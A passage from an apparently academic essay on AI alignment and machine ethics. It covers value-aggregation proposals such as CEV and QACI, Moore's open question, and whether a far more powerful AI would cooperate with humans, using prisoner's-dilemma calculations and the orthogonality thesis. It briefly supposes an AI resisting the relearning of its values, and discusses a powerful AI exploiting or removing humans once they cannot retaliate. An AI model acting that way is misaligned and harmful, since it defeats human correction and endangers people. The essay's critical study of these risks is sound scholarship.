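Here n is the number of people, u_d is the rating by person d, and f is a curve that gives more weight to raising low ratings than high ones. Suppose two people rate one future at 0.9 and 0.2, and another at 0.5 each. A plain average is higher for the first future, at 0.55 to 0.5. With f(u) = (3u − u²)/2, the second scores higher, at 0.625 to about 0.61. Hibbard considered using only the lowest rating, in the spirit of John Rawls's theory of justice, but then the AI would help only the least contented person.

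Anyone who would be dead counts as 0. If the AI left them out, it could raise the average by killing people who were hard to please. It also gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please, because only the values of people alive at the start count. However, Hibbard doesn't want future generations to live by our values, so he has the AI relearn people's values periodically. An AI designed only to maximise its current score might try to prevent this, so he makes relearning a fixed part of the design that the AI doesn't choose.

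Hibbard's simulated voters see the future in detail but keep their present prejudices, whereas Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they were wiser. Hibbard accepts that his approach means trusting the majority, and mentions that slavery lasted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy.

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) gives people time to think. Someone receives a file containing a question, works on it for a while and stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer *would have been* if the file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, define this mathematically. In simplified form, it works like this:

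1. Consider all the universes that a universal quantum computer could compute, and give simpler ones more weight.
2. Find our place among them by searching for two huge files, which might contain the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia.
3. Find the question file by searching for a pair of programs. One splits the state w of the world into the question q and everything else, so that split(w) = (q, rest). The other puts them back together.
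4. Swap in a new question q′ of the same length, which gives a slightly different world, w′ = join(q′, rest).
5. Follow w′ forward until a signed answer appears.
6. Read the answer as a formula that gives every possible action a score.
7. Combine the scores from all the places where the search may have found the right files, and have the AI look for an action with a high score.

Step 3 is difficult because many pairs of programs would find the question in our world but return nonsense in other worlds. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, relies on the hope that the successful cases will outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson favour simple, fast programs and changed worlds that share as much of their past as possible with ours. The signature in step 5 must be something we can compute and the AI can't. They suggest computing it might require a quantum computer,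 with the AI restricted to ordinary computers, but they don't supply a function that works.

The proposals differ in how much they define and how much they leave for the world to supply:

| Proposal | Defined mathematically | Left as a pointer or an assumption | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEV | Nothing: the definition is in English | Living people's minds, and the extrapolation itself | Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete as he published it, but *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists posts on QACI as a way to implement CEV |
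| MetaEthical.AI | The route from brain models to a goal | Complete models of the world and the brains in it | As of July 2026, Ku's forum profile listed no post about the project after the talk in April 2021 |
| Hibbard's agent | How it learns, collects ratings and combines them | The list of people, the observations of them, and the exact curve f | Hibbard last revised the book in November 2015 |
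| QACI | How to find the question, change it and use the answer | The files, the signature function, and the people who answer | It is unclear whether anyone is still developing it |

### Whether idealised values would converge

Yudkowsky's definition gives an AI little to do if people's extrapolated wishes don't agree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is best, gives reasons to expect disagreement. People now agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and with better technology we could pursue our final purposes more directly. A life designed for maximum pleasure might turn into featureless bliss with hardly any preferences, which wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks fulfilled preferences are what matters. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from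 the same place in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. They would also need similar ways of reflecting. One might trust her intuitions while the other trusts simple theories, and they might differ on how far to move from their original views. An objectively correct way of reflecting would solve this problem, but Forethought argues that people who base morality on our attitudes have little reason to believe in one, since they usually take that position because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct.

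Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that a single moral theory would persuade everyone. CEV therefore acts only where people's wishes agree, and it requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Almost everyone would object to an AI turning the solar system into paperclips, even if they had never considered the possibility. If Waser is right that foresight leads intelligent agents to cooperate, their wishes might agree on much more. Still, an AI that acted only on near-universal agreement might prevent catastrophes and do little else.

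Giving each person a separate AI that follows only that person's volition would avoid the need for agreement. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how people may affect one another. It also works badly for infants, because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, and extrapolating its mind alone might produce a kind of super-infant.

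Forethought's own answer is for groups with different values to trade. Suppose most people want a future that fits today's moral common sense, while a minority want as much total well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Nobody would have to change their values, but threats could spoil the trade, because a group might threaten to create something the others hate unless they gave way. Leake and Persson consider a bargaining rule that would make threats less effective when the AI combines scores. Someone has to choose such a rule before the AI can combine anyone's wishes, so the rule can't come from combining them.

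### Whether the procedure is the right one

If "friendly" means "whatever this procedure recommends", the recommendation is right by definition, whichever procedure we choose. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Fred would have good reason to object if we called the result his volition.

One safeguard is to let the procedure correct itself. Yudkowsky hoped the programmers would only need to get it approximately right, since humanity's extrapolated wishes could then improve it. Ku similarly hopes for a theory that will revise itself into the correct one if it starts out adequate. But a bad enough procedure won't detect its own faults, and Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard.

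As another safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted future and say only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge. Some Americans in 1800 would have been appalled to learn that slavery would end, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge's reaction is most reliable when the procedure has changed our values only a little, but a procedure that changes them so little also corrects few of our mistakes.

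Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. Yudkowsky's reply to similar worries is that anyone who calls people rotten must be judging them by a better standard. A human mind produced that standard, so a good extrapolation of human values should find it. This seems right for people who would be ashamed of their cruelty if they thought about it. The harder case is a sadist who would approve of his cruelty after any amount of reflection, where CEV relies on other people's wishes to outweigh his.

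All these proposals also rest on the normative premise that an AI ought to do what people would want under certain conditions. Yudkowsky admits this when he writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

### Whether the goal would survive better physics

An AI might also learn that a word in its goal refers to nothing. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks the goal "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way.

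Tegmark argues that a goal for the whole future of the universe would have to specify, quantum effects aside, how every particle should be arranged at the end of time, if time has an end. Some physical quantities, such as entropy, computing capacity, or the fraction of matter that belongs to human bodies, would probably remain well defined however much the AI learned. But nobody has shown that maximising any of these would be good for us, or even that we would survive it. He concludes that we don't yet know of a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

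This is a serious problem for a goal written directly in terms of souls or meaning. CEV partly addresses it, because it is based on what people would want if they knew the truth. In the example about Steve, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When he learns that no such beings exist, his wish to stop hating grows stronger. Someone who wanted to save souls might likewise turn out to care about something that does exist, such as the people themselves.

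Tegmark also points out that most possible arrangements of particles contain no people, planets or stars, so we have no idea how good they are. Hibbard's agent would need ratings only for futures it might bring about. But a powerful AI could bring about very strange futures, and the simulated people might not understand what they were rating.

The proposals still need a description of people that will remain valid as physics improves. Ku's program assumes a list of the basic things in the world, which the AI or some other source must provide. QACI looks for strings of bits, which should be easier to recognise than souls under a new theory of physics. But it searches only universes that a quantum computer could compute. If ours isn't one of them, the AI might find the question file only in an imitation of our world, or not at all.

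## Are derivations from definitions tautological or question-begging?

John Locke thought people could prove moral truths as rigorously as Euclid proved theorems about triangles. His example, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), was "where there is no property there is no injustice". He defined property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of such a right, so anyone who understands both words can see that the sentence must be true. Locke thought a definition could capture injustice completely because people made up the idea, just as they made up the idea of a perfect circle. By contrast, we can't learn everything about gold by defining "gold", because gold exists in nature and we have to investigate it.

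In section 12 of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume contrasted Pythagoras's theorem with Locke's claim that where there is no property, there is no injustice. Defining the theorem's terms isn't enough to show that it is true, he wrote, because that also takes "a train of reasoning and enquiry". Locke's claim needs only the definition of injustice as a violation of property, so Hume called it "nothing but a more imperfect definition".

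Hume seems right about this example. If we replace "property" and "injustice" with Locke's definitions, we get "where nobody has a right to anything, nobody violates a right". A thief can agree with that and go on stealing. To show that the thief acts wrongly, Locke would have to prove that the owner has a right to the stolen goods, and the definitions don't establish who has a right to what. Locke planned to start his full demonstration from God's existence and our dependence on God, but he never wrote it. When his friend William Molyneux pressed him to, he replied that the Gospel already contained a perfect ethics.

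People still make Locke's claim. In *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI* (2025), Spivack proposes to derive ethical principles for AI systems from pure rationality, "making them as irrefutable as mathematical theorems".

### Moore's open question

The theorems about Hume's Law don't rule out moral definitions, so critics need a separate argument against them. G. E. Moore gave the best-known one in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Applied to the definition of "good" as "pleasant", it runs:

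1. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be the same question as "this is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. The second question is pointless, but the first is not. Someone who understands both words can still wonder whether the pleasure a bully takes in bullying is good.
3. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".
4. The same happens with any other definition. So nobody can define "good".

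Moore concluded that goodness is a simple quality, as yellow is. Yellow things reflect light in a particular way, but that isn't what "yellow" means. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with some other quality that good things have the "naturalistic fallacy". Many writers now use the phrase more loosely. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, in *Taking Principles Seriously*, use it for any attempt to derive an ought from an is. Moore was objecting to definitions of "good", and he objected equally to definitions in terms of something supernatural, such as God's will.

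In 1939 William Frankena replied that the charge begs the question. Someone who says that goodness is pleasantness has confused two qualities only if there are two, which Moore had to prove. The open question doesn't prove it, because a correct definition may not be obvious even to people who use the word well. Step 4 doesn't follow either, since a few failed definitions don't show that every definition will fail.

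A weaker version of Moore's argument survives these replies. If people fully understand a proposed definition and still doubt that whatever fits it is good, their doubt is evidence that the definition doesn't match what they mean by "good". Whoever proposed it then has to present it as a stipulation or a discovery.

### Replacing words with their definitions

Locke described a way to test such arguments. If someone uses "justice" to mean taking what other people have worked for without their consent, he wrote, we can strip away the name and everything that was true of the act will still be true of it. We can do the same to an argument by replacing each defined word with its definition, then asking whether the conclusion still gives anyone a reason to do anything. The conclusion may turn out to be a tautology, or a premise may beg the question. The argument may also rely on a shift of meaning,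 where the premises support the conclusion only if a word has its defined sense, but the author needs the conclusion to hold in the ordinary sense. An argument with none of these faults may still have false premises.

A commenter once applied much the same test to Mark Waser's argument in *Intelligence vs Wisdom*. Waser started from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and put different adjectives before "goals". Adding "specified" gave his definition of intelligence, "personal" gave consciousness, and "maximal", meaning as many and as varied as possible, gave wisdom. He concluded that we need artificial wisdom, because a wise system would not sacrifice all of humanity's goals to one of its own.

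A commenter objected that Waser had merely defined "wisdom" as whatever makes an AI safe. When the commenter replaced three words in the definitions with "quaesarthago", "moritaeneou" and "vincredulcem", he or she could no longer connect the definitions with anything familiar. Waser accepted the nonsense words and used them to restate his view. He said that a vincredulcem tries to achieve everyone's goals, and insisted that this was different from the usual idea of a safe AI.

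Waser seems to be right that the two differ. In the same discussion, someone imagined an AI that creates a new race of people with excellent lives and leaves existing humans out because they aren't good enough. Such an AI might achieve many goals without achieving ours. "A wise AI is safe" is therefore not a tautology, but this also means Waser can't establish it by definition.

### Pernar on the good as fitness

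Stefan Pernar argued in 2009 that the good is whatever increases fitness, that compassion increases fitness, and that any sufficiently rational mind will therefore value compassion. If "good" is replaced with "what increases fitness", his definition becomes the tautology "what increases fitness increases fitness". "Compassion is good" becomes "compassion increases fitness", a claim about evolution that could be false. But that claim gives a reason to be compassionate only to someone who wants to be fit, and Pernar wanted a reason for every rational mind. He gets one by going back to the ordinary sense of "good", so the main fault in his argument is that the meaning of "good" changes.

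A critic in the online debate about his argument imagined self-replicating nanobots destroying all life on Earth. The nanobots would clearly be fitter than what they replaced, but the critic couldn't see what that had to do with goodness.

Pernar's own paper supports the critic. Pernar first explains the good as what natural selection has left. He then changes an AI's goal to "good is what is human", which means treating each person as if they were already maximally fit, to stop it from turning all matter into computing hardware in pursuit of fitness. A later section has a third version, "good is what increases human fitness". If "good" meant "fit", he would have no reason to object to the hardware, so he must be using some other standard of what is good.

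The paper also weakens the premise about compassion. According to Pernar, a child's existence shows only that its parents were fit, and humans may prove less fit than cockroaches if we destroy ourselves in a nuclear war. He calls it "speculation" to say that one belief is better than another before the outcome of natural selection is known. By that standard, nobody, however rational, can yet know that compassion is good.

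*What is good* makes a similar argument from what it openly calls a tautology: whatever is best at continuing to exist will exist more. It adds that if you repeatedly bet everything you have at a 90 per cent chance of winning, your chance of surviving 50 bets is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. This calculation is useful to anyone who wants to avoid ruin, but it doesn't support the essay's next step, which is to call actions that oppose ruin "good".

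*Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, a dissertation on evolutionary ethics, handles this step more openly. It treats claims about what is "of intrinsic value to each and every human being" as normative premises, which readers can see and dispute. Such a claim could still mean either that everyone *does* value the thing or that everyone *ought* to, and observation can establish only the first.

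### How rational is sufficiently rational?

Critics pointed out to Pernar that some people have no compassion. He answered that this was evidence about their rationality more than about his claim. One critic replied that the same reasoning could support any creed, since a believer could say that every sufficiently rational mind accepts the one true religion and that unbelief is a disorder.

Pernar compared people without compassion to people born blind, whose existence doesn't show that sight is useless. But we can test whether someone is blind without asking what they think of sight. Pernar would likewise need a test of rationality that doesn't count compassion in a person's favour. If people who reasoned better about other subjects also turned out to be more compassionate, he would have some evidence. Without such a test, "sufficiently rational" could mean "rational enough to value compassion",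 which would make his claim a tautology.

The same problem came up in another online debate. One participant wanted to build an AI that valued rationality for its own sake, including consistency, evidence and freedom from bias, and hoped that it might work out morality. A critic answered that this included human morality in the definition of "rational", so building a rational AI would be as hard as building a Friendly one. The participant denied this, and said only that a rational agent might be able to deduce morality. That is a fair answer, but the deduction still has to be found. If morality is part of the definition, programmers can't build a rational AI until they know how to build a moral one.

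Ben Goertzel is also drawn to a richer definition of intelligence. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he says his practical work separates an agent's goals from its methods of achieving them. But reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse seems to him a stupid goal, and he would like to interpret "intelligence" in a way that accounts for this. He presents the view as an intuition, not something he has proved. Under such an interpretation, a machine with that goal would not count as fully intelligent, but it could still carry the goal out.

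### Waser on morality and selfishness

In 2014 Waser adopted Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as whatever regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. Substituting this definition turns "we should build a moral AI" into "we should build an AI that regulates selfishness and makes cooperation possible", which has content and so isn't a tautology. But Haidt meant to describe what moral systems do. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012) he warned that if the definition were used as a standard of right and wrong, cults and fascist societies that cooperated well would rate highly. Anyone who concludes from the definition alone that an AI *ought* to promote cooperation is shifting from Haidt's sense of "moral" to the ordinary one.

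Waser avoids this shift where he says that an ought depends on an intention. On that reading, his argument has none of the three faults, but it proves only an instrumental ought. In the same sense, a system that intends to rule the world ought to do what gives it power.

The definition also contains the word "selfishness", which the 2014 paper leaves undefined. An earlier list of rules by Waser, in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, begins with "You should not be selfish". What this rule requires depends on the meaning we put in:

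| "Selfish" means | The rule becomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing your own goals | You should not pursue your own goals | Conflicts with Waser's third rule, which includes your goals among those to fulfil |
| Giving your own goals more weight than you should | You should not give your own goals more weight than you should | Tautology |
| Giving your own goals more weight than other people's | You should give everyone's goals equal weight | Has content, but begs the question against an egoist |

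The third meaning fits Waser best, since his third rule counts everyone's goals equally. It is a serious moral view, and some utilitarians hold something like it. But egoists deny this view, so it can't serve as a premise in an argument meant to persuade them.

A commenter added that "selfish" suits people because we start out with self-centred goals and weigh them against others. An AI needn't have self-centred goals. If it makes its creator happy at the expense of everyone else, is it selfish? What if it makes humanity happy at the expense of other animals? In 2014 Waser applied the word to a whole species, writing that we would be "selfish and immoral" to expect an AI to save humanity regardless of the harm to other civilisations. By then the word covered much more than individuals who put their own interests first.

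Complaints of this kind are common in machine ethics, and some come from people who think derivation is possible. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Voss objected to "vague and shifting definitions" and said that Hall confused description with prescription. He also criticised Hall for rejecting the possibility of a rationally derived morality.

### Morari on intelligence

Morari argues that enough intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to pursue goals effectively, always brings ethical cognition. He answers the charge that this definition guarantees his conclusion by comparing it with the one his critics use. They define intelligence as optimisation power, the ability to steer the future towards particular outcomes. Morari calls his own definition "the same concept, stated completely", because he thinks his critics describe what intelligence achieves without asking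 what it requires.

This answer works for the definition as he first states it. A paperclip maximizer that outwitted humanity would be pursuing its goal effectively, so the definition doesn't exclude it. Only the later claim could exclude it, namely that such a system would need an accurate picture of itself in the world and that this picture would make it ethical. That claim is about what intelligence requires, so he has to prove it separately.

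But Morari also says that ethical cognition is "constitutive" of intelligence, which makes it sound like part of the definition. Suppose we define flying as moving through the air without support from the ground, and someone says that flying requires wings. A hot-air balloon is a counterexample. If they "complete" the definition by adding wings, the balloon no longer counts as flying, but it stays in the air. Similarly, a machine that could turn the world into paperclips would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent.

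Morari tries to shift the burden of proof by asking his opponents for an engineering account of how such a machine could work. That is a reasonable request of people who predict that someone will build one. But he claims that the machine is a *logical contradiction*, and the lack of a blueprint doesn't establish that. His argument depends on a rigorous demonstration that a system can't reshape the world without the kind of mind he describes, and near the end he lists that demonstration as work still to do.

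The more serious problem is Morari's definition of "ethical cognition" as concern for the integrity of the systems one is embedded in. With this definition, his conclusion is that a powerful intelligence will look after whatever it depends on. This may well be true, and it is not a tautology. But a cattle farmer looks after his herd and then sends the animals to slaughter, and a paperclip maximizer could look after its mines and power stations. To rule out a machine that kills everyone, Morari needs "ethical" in the ordinary sense, so his argument again relies on a shift of meaning.

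It happens again when he calls the coordination of competing subgoals "functionally equivalent" to ethics. An army planning a massacre also coordinates competing subgoals when it balances speed against fuel and secrecy against manpower. If that counts as ethical reasoning, then reasoning ethically does not protect against massacres.

His claim that failing to act on ethical knowledge is a lack of intelligence works for the smoker, who wants to live and is pursuing that goal badly. But a factory owner who knows that his waste poisons people downstream, and who neither needs nor cares about them, may be pursuing all his goals effectively. If ethics requires him to stop, he is a counterexample to the claim. If ethics covers only what he depends on, he has done nothing unethical.

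The twentieth century was humanity's most knowledgeable era and also produced its worst atrocities, which Morari explains as failures to integrate knowledge with action. He sees a related danger here, and says one must advance this explanation carefully "to avoid unfalsifiability". He is right to be careful, because the officials who organised the Nazi deportations coordinated trains across a continent at war, which doesn't look like poor integration. If their crimes alone count as proof of poor integration, then "sufficiently intelligent" can be made to fit any case, just as "sufficiently rational" can.

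Morari also considers biological evolution as a possible counterexample, since it has reshaped the planet without any ethics. He replies that intelligence requires an internal representation of the world, which evolution lacks. But someone who mentions evolution may be doubting that powerful systems need such a representation, so this reply begs the question. A better reply would be that evolution pursues no goals and so falls outside his definition.

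### Mathematics, water and ordinary moral beliefs

Hume's remark about Pythagoras suggests that a derivation in ethics could be as surprising as one in mathematics, which is one defence of arguments from definitions. Harsanyi's theorem is a good example, but its axioms are explicitly moral.

Mathematicians need axioms as well as definitions. For example, a triangle on a globe can have one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. It has three right angles and three equal sides, so Pythagoras's theorem is false of it. The theorem follows only if we add assumptions about flat space. Goertzel wrote in *Ethics as an Attractor* that even "2 + 2 = 4" is true only relative to a formal system that defines the terms. His father replied that it would be true even if the universe ceased to exist.

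Someone who compares ethics to mathematics has to state the axioms and explain why an agent should accept them. The moral words must also keep the same meaning from the axioms to the conclusion. If the conclusion is supposed to motivate an agent that doesn't yet care about others, a proof alone won't be enough. For example, a builder who knows that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle can use one to make a square corner, but knowing this doesn't give her a reason to want a square corner.

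Another defence uses the discovery that water is H₂O. In 1700 it was an open question whether water was a compound of two gases, yet it turned out to be one. So even if "is fitness good?" is an open question, goodness might still turn out to be fitness. This is the strongest reply to Moore, because it shows that two words with different meanings can stand for the same thing.

To use it, Pernar would need the kind of evidence chemists had. People already agreed on samples of water and used the word "water" for whatever those samples were made of. Our examples of goodness don't fit his theory very well. We think it is good to care for a dying stranger, though this may do nothing for anyone's fitness, and we don't admire a conqueror for fathering hundreds of children.

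Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another difficulty in the early 1990s. If people on another planet used the word "water" for a different liquid, we would say that they meant something else by it. But if they used "good" to praise actions and settle disputes, as we do, and applied it to different things, we would probably say that they *disagreed* with us about what is good. If so, "good" doesn't simply stand for whatever quality explains a community's use of the word.

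Definitional arguments have their best chance of succeeding under the philosopher Frank Jackson's account of moral language. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he holds that moral words get their meaning from a whole network of ordinary beliefs. Some of these beliefs lead from facts to moral judgements, for example that intentional killing is normally wrong. Others connect moral judgements with one another, for example that rights impose duties of respect. Still others connect moral judgements with behaviour, for example that people who judge an act right normally have some desire to do it.

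On this account, rightness is the property that fits the network of moral claims, or comes near enough. We can state this without moral words by replacing each one with a letter: there is a property R that intentional killings normally lack, that people normally have some desire to see in their own acts once they notice it, and so on. Nobody could check the whole network at a glance, so a correct definition might still leave Moore's question open.

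Fitness matches this network poorly. Killing a rival's children can increase the killer's fitness, and few people want to have as many descendants as possible. Morari's concern for whatever one depends on matches a little better, since people have some desire to protect what they need. But ordinary morality also forbids us to harm people we could easily do without. To use Jackson's method, either author would have to show that his definition fits our moral beliefs better than its rivals, which means starting from those beliefs.

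Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory*, doubts that the method can settle anything, because people are confused about what moral words mean and so will also disagree about which beliefs belong in the network. He lists eleven meanings that people give to "morally good", from producing the most pleasure for the most people to resisting entropy for as long as possible. He advises people to stop using the disputed word and argue about the facts. For example, two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it have nothing left to dispute once they talk about vibrations and experiences instead.

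We can't always follow this advice. As Muehlhauser grants, a judge applying a ban on vehicles in a playground must decide whether roller skates are vehicles. But the advice works well on Morari's argument. Without the word "ethical", his claim is that a powerful AI that understands its situation will take care of whatever it needs. Whether it will take care of us then depends on whether it needs us, which no definition can establish.

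## Does self-interest give an intelligent agent reason to treat others well?

Even if everyone agrees on what "ethical" and "intelligent" mean, we still need to know whether an agent that pursues its own goals will do better by treating others well. Waser thinks it will if it has enough foresight. We can test this with game theory by varying separately how far ahead an agent looks and how much power others have over it.

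### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. With the usual payoffs, you get:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

If you play only once, defecting gives you a better result whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if they had both cooperated.

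Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the next round counts compared with this one. Far-sighted players have a δ close to 1. Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect, and then defects for ever:

1. If you always cooperate, you get 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
2. If you defect, you get 5 now and at most 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
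3. So cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ ½.

Cooperation therefore pays when the next round counts at least half as much as this one, which supports Waser's view. But it pays only if the other player is willing to cooperate. Against someone who always defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so two far-sighted players can also end up defecting forever.

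Now suppose that you can defect for ever and the other player can't do anything about it. You get 5 in every round instead of 3, so cooperation never pays:

| Weight of the next round (δ) | Always cooperate | Defect, with punishment | Defect, without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 500 |

Against a weaker player, you gain more from defecting the more you value future payoffs (the higher δ is). Your total gain is 2/(1 − δ), which is 20 when δ is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.99.

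Cooperation can fail even if the weaker player isn't helpless. Suppose retaliation leaves you with p in each later round instead of 1. By the same calculation, cooperation is in your interest when δ ≥ 2/(5 − p). If p is 2, the next round has to count at least two thirds as much as this one. If p is 3 or more, cooperation isn't in your interest no matter how much you value later rounds. We can also read p as what you would get by removing the other player and using its resources yourself. A more intelligent agent might find better ways to work together, which would make cooperation more valuable, or it might find ways to do without the other player, which would raise p.

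Jariwala (2025) ran a small simulation of this difference in *Ethical Attractors*. A simple learning program that remembered only the previous round played 5,000 training games of 100 rounds each. With symmetric payoffs, it learned to cooperate 98.5 per cent of the time with an opponent that retaliated by copying its last move. It cooperated about 4 per cent of the time with an opponent that moved at random.

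### Agents that nobody can threaten

Goertzel noticed this limit in 2008, when he argued in *Ethics as an Attractor* that an oppressed human underclass can eventually revolt because its members are roughly as capable as their rulers. He imagined a society like the one in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, where the rulers are smarter and stronger than the underclass. The rulers kill or promote any capable person born into the underclass, and kill or demote any incapable person born among themselves. After some generations, he expected people to behave ethically within each class while the upper class exploited the lower.

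Goertzel thought this unlikely among humans, whose brains are much the same, but AIs could differ enormously in design and computing power. He added that parents and children are a different case because their positions reverse. Parents have reason not to punish a child too harshly, since that child may later choose their nursing home.

Waser replied in the comments that slavery was a counterexample. He argued that slavery ended because it was economically worse than cooperation in the long run, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been drastically less capable than their owners, despite what racists believed.

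Goertzel's answer seems right. Slavery wastes the abilities of people who could run a farm or invent a machine, so an owner might gain more by dealing with them as free workers. But this reason for treating people well doesn't apply when the stronger side no longer needs their work. Farmers looked after their horses while they needed them, but kept far fewer once they had tractors. History also supports Waser less than he suggests, since slaves in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and American slaveholders fought a war to keep slavery.

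Waser has a better reply in comparative advantage, the economic idea that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than anyone she could hire still gains by hiring a typist, because she can spend the time on legal work. A busy AI might similarly pay people to do simple jobs. But the typist's work has to be worth her wages, and people need land, food and energy. An AI that could take these and use them to run more copies of itself might gain more than our work was worth.

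In *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked Waser, in his paraphrase, what happens if the AI is so powerful that "puny humans can't threaten it". Waser replied that a diverse group outperforms a single huge agent, a claim he takes from Scott Page's book *The Difference* (2008), and that a huge mind would have trouble coordinating its parts.

In the game's terms, Waser claims that p stays below 3, because nothing the AI could do alone would be worth as much as cooperation. Even if diversity is that valuable, the AI might not need humans to get it. It could train a variety of other systems, or keep a few thousand people and kill the rest. The argument protects humanity in general only if billions of people supply something an AI couldn't get more easily elsewhere.

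Waser also wanted to give AIs an unbreakable emotional rule against wanting to be "without peer". The rule would help, because an agent with equals still has someone to fear. But if self-interest already gave every intelligent agent a reason to avoid becoming all-powerful, designers wouldn't need to add the rule.

### The orthogonality thesis

Now suppose you also care about the other player's payoff, giving it a weight of w compared with your own. Cooperating with each other is then worth 3 + 3w to you, while exploiting the other player, who gets 0, is worth 5. So you will cooperate whenever w is at least two thirds, even if nobody can punish you. An all-powerful AI would be safe to live with if intelligence made it care about others in this way.

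Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that self-interest wouldn't give an intelligent agent reason to treat others well. Under his orthogonality thesis, which Morari tries to refute, even a superintelligence could have a final goal like counting the grains of sand on a beach. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

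Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, learning about right and wrong wouldn't change an AI's desires, which would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or it might become highly intelligent without forming those beliefs. He even allows that moral facts might motivate everyone who fully understands them, because an agent could be a superb planner and still lack the ability to understand them. Similarly, the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be good at planning.

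Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim: highly intelligent agents *can exist* with almost any goal, provided that the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't concern the agent's own intelligence. One of his arguments uses an oracle, an AI that only answers questions:

1. Suppose we can build an oracle that accurately predicts the results of any action.
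2. We attach it to a human-level AI with some goal G.
3. The human-level AI asks the oracle about its options and picks the one that best serves G.
4. Together they make up a superintelligent system with goal G.

Step 2 is plausible for a wide range of goals, since people have wanted almost everything, including to torture others for entertainment. Anyone who rejects the conclusion probably has to deny that anyone could build such an oracle. But every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be odd if only agents with particular goals could have this skill.

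Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent AIs will end up with the same few goals. A designer who wanted an AI to have a particular goal would try to stop it from drifting away from that goal, so the drift would have to happen despite those efforts. He accepts that his arguments don't prove the orthogonality thesis for the AIs we could actually build, but he thinks they make it more likely.

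The best case against the thesis comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. An AI able to take over the world would have to reason well about almost everything, including subjects nobody trained it on. If it can discover new mathematics, it may also discover that suffering is bad and that paperclips don't matter. People have used reason to overcome some of their instincts, and an AI might likewise question its original goal. On this view, Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence leaves out a crucial ability, judging what is worth doing, and real systems may not be able to become excellent planners without also becoming good at it.

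This could be true, but the comparison with mathematics is doubtful. Someone who denies a theorem will eventually contradict himself, whereas Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula can aim to maximise suffering without ever doing so. An AI could therefore remove every inconsistency from its goals and still be cruel. The realist has to explain what else would lead the AI to the moral truth and what would make it act on that truth.

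Another objection is that the thesis concerns what is possible, while we want to know what is likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they train their systems on large amounts of human writing. Petersen and Morari also doubt that a highly intelligent system could have a goal as simple as making paperclips. The thesis is compatible with all of this. It shows only that intelligence would not be enough to make a powerful AI safe, not that such an AI would be dangerous.

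### Cooperation without kindness

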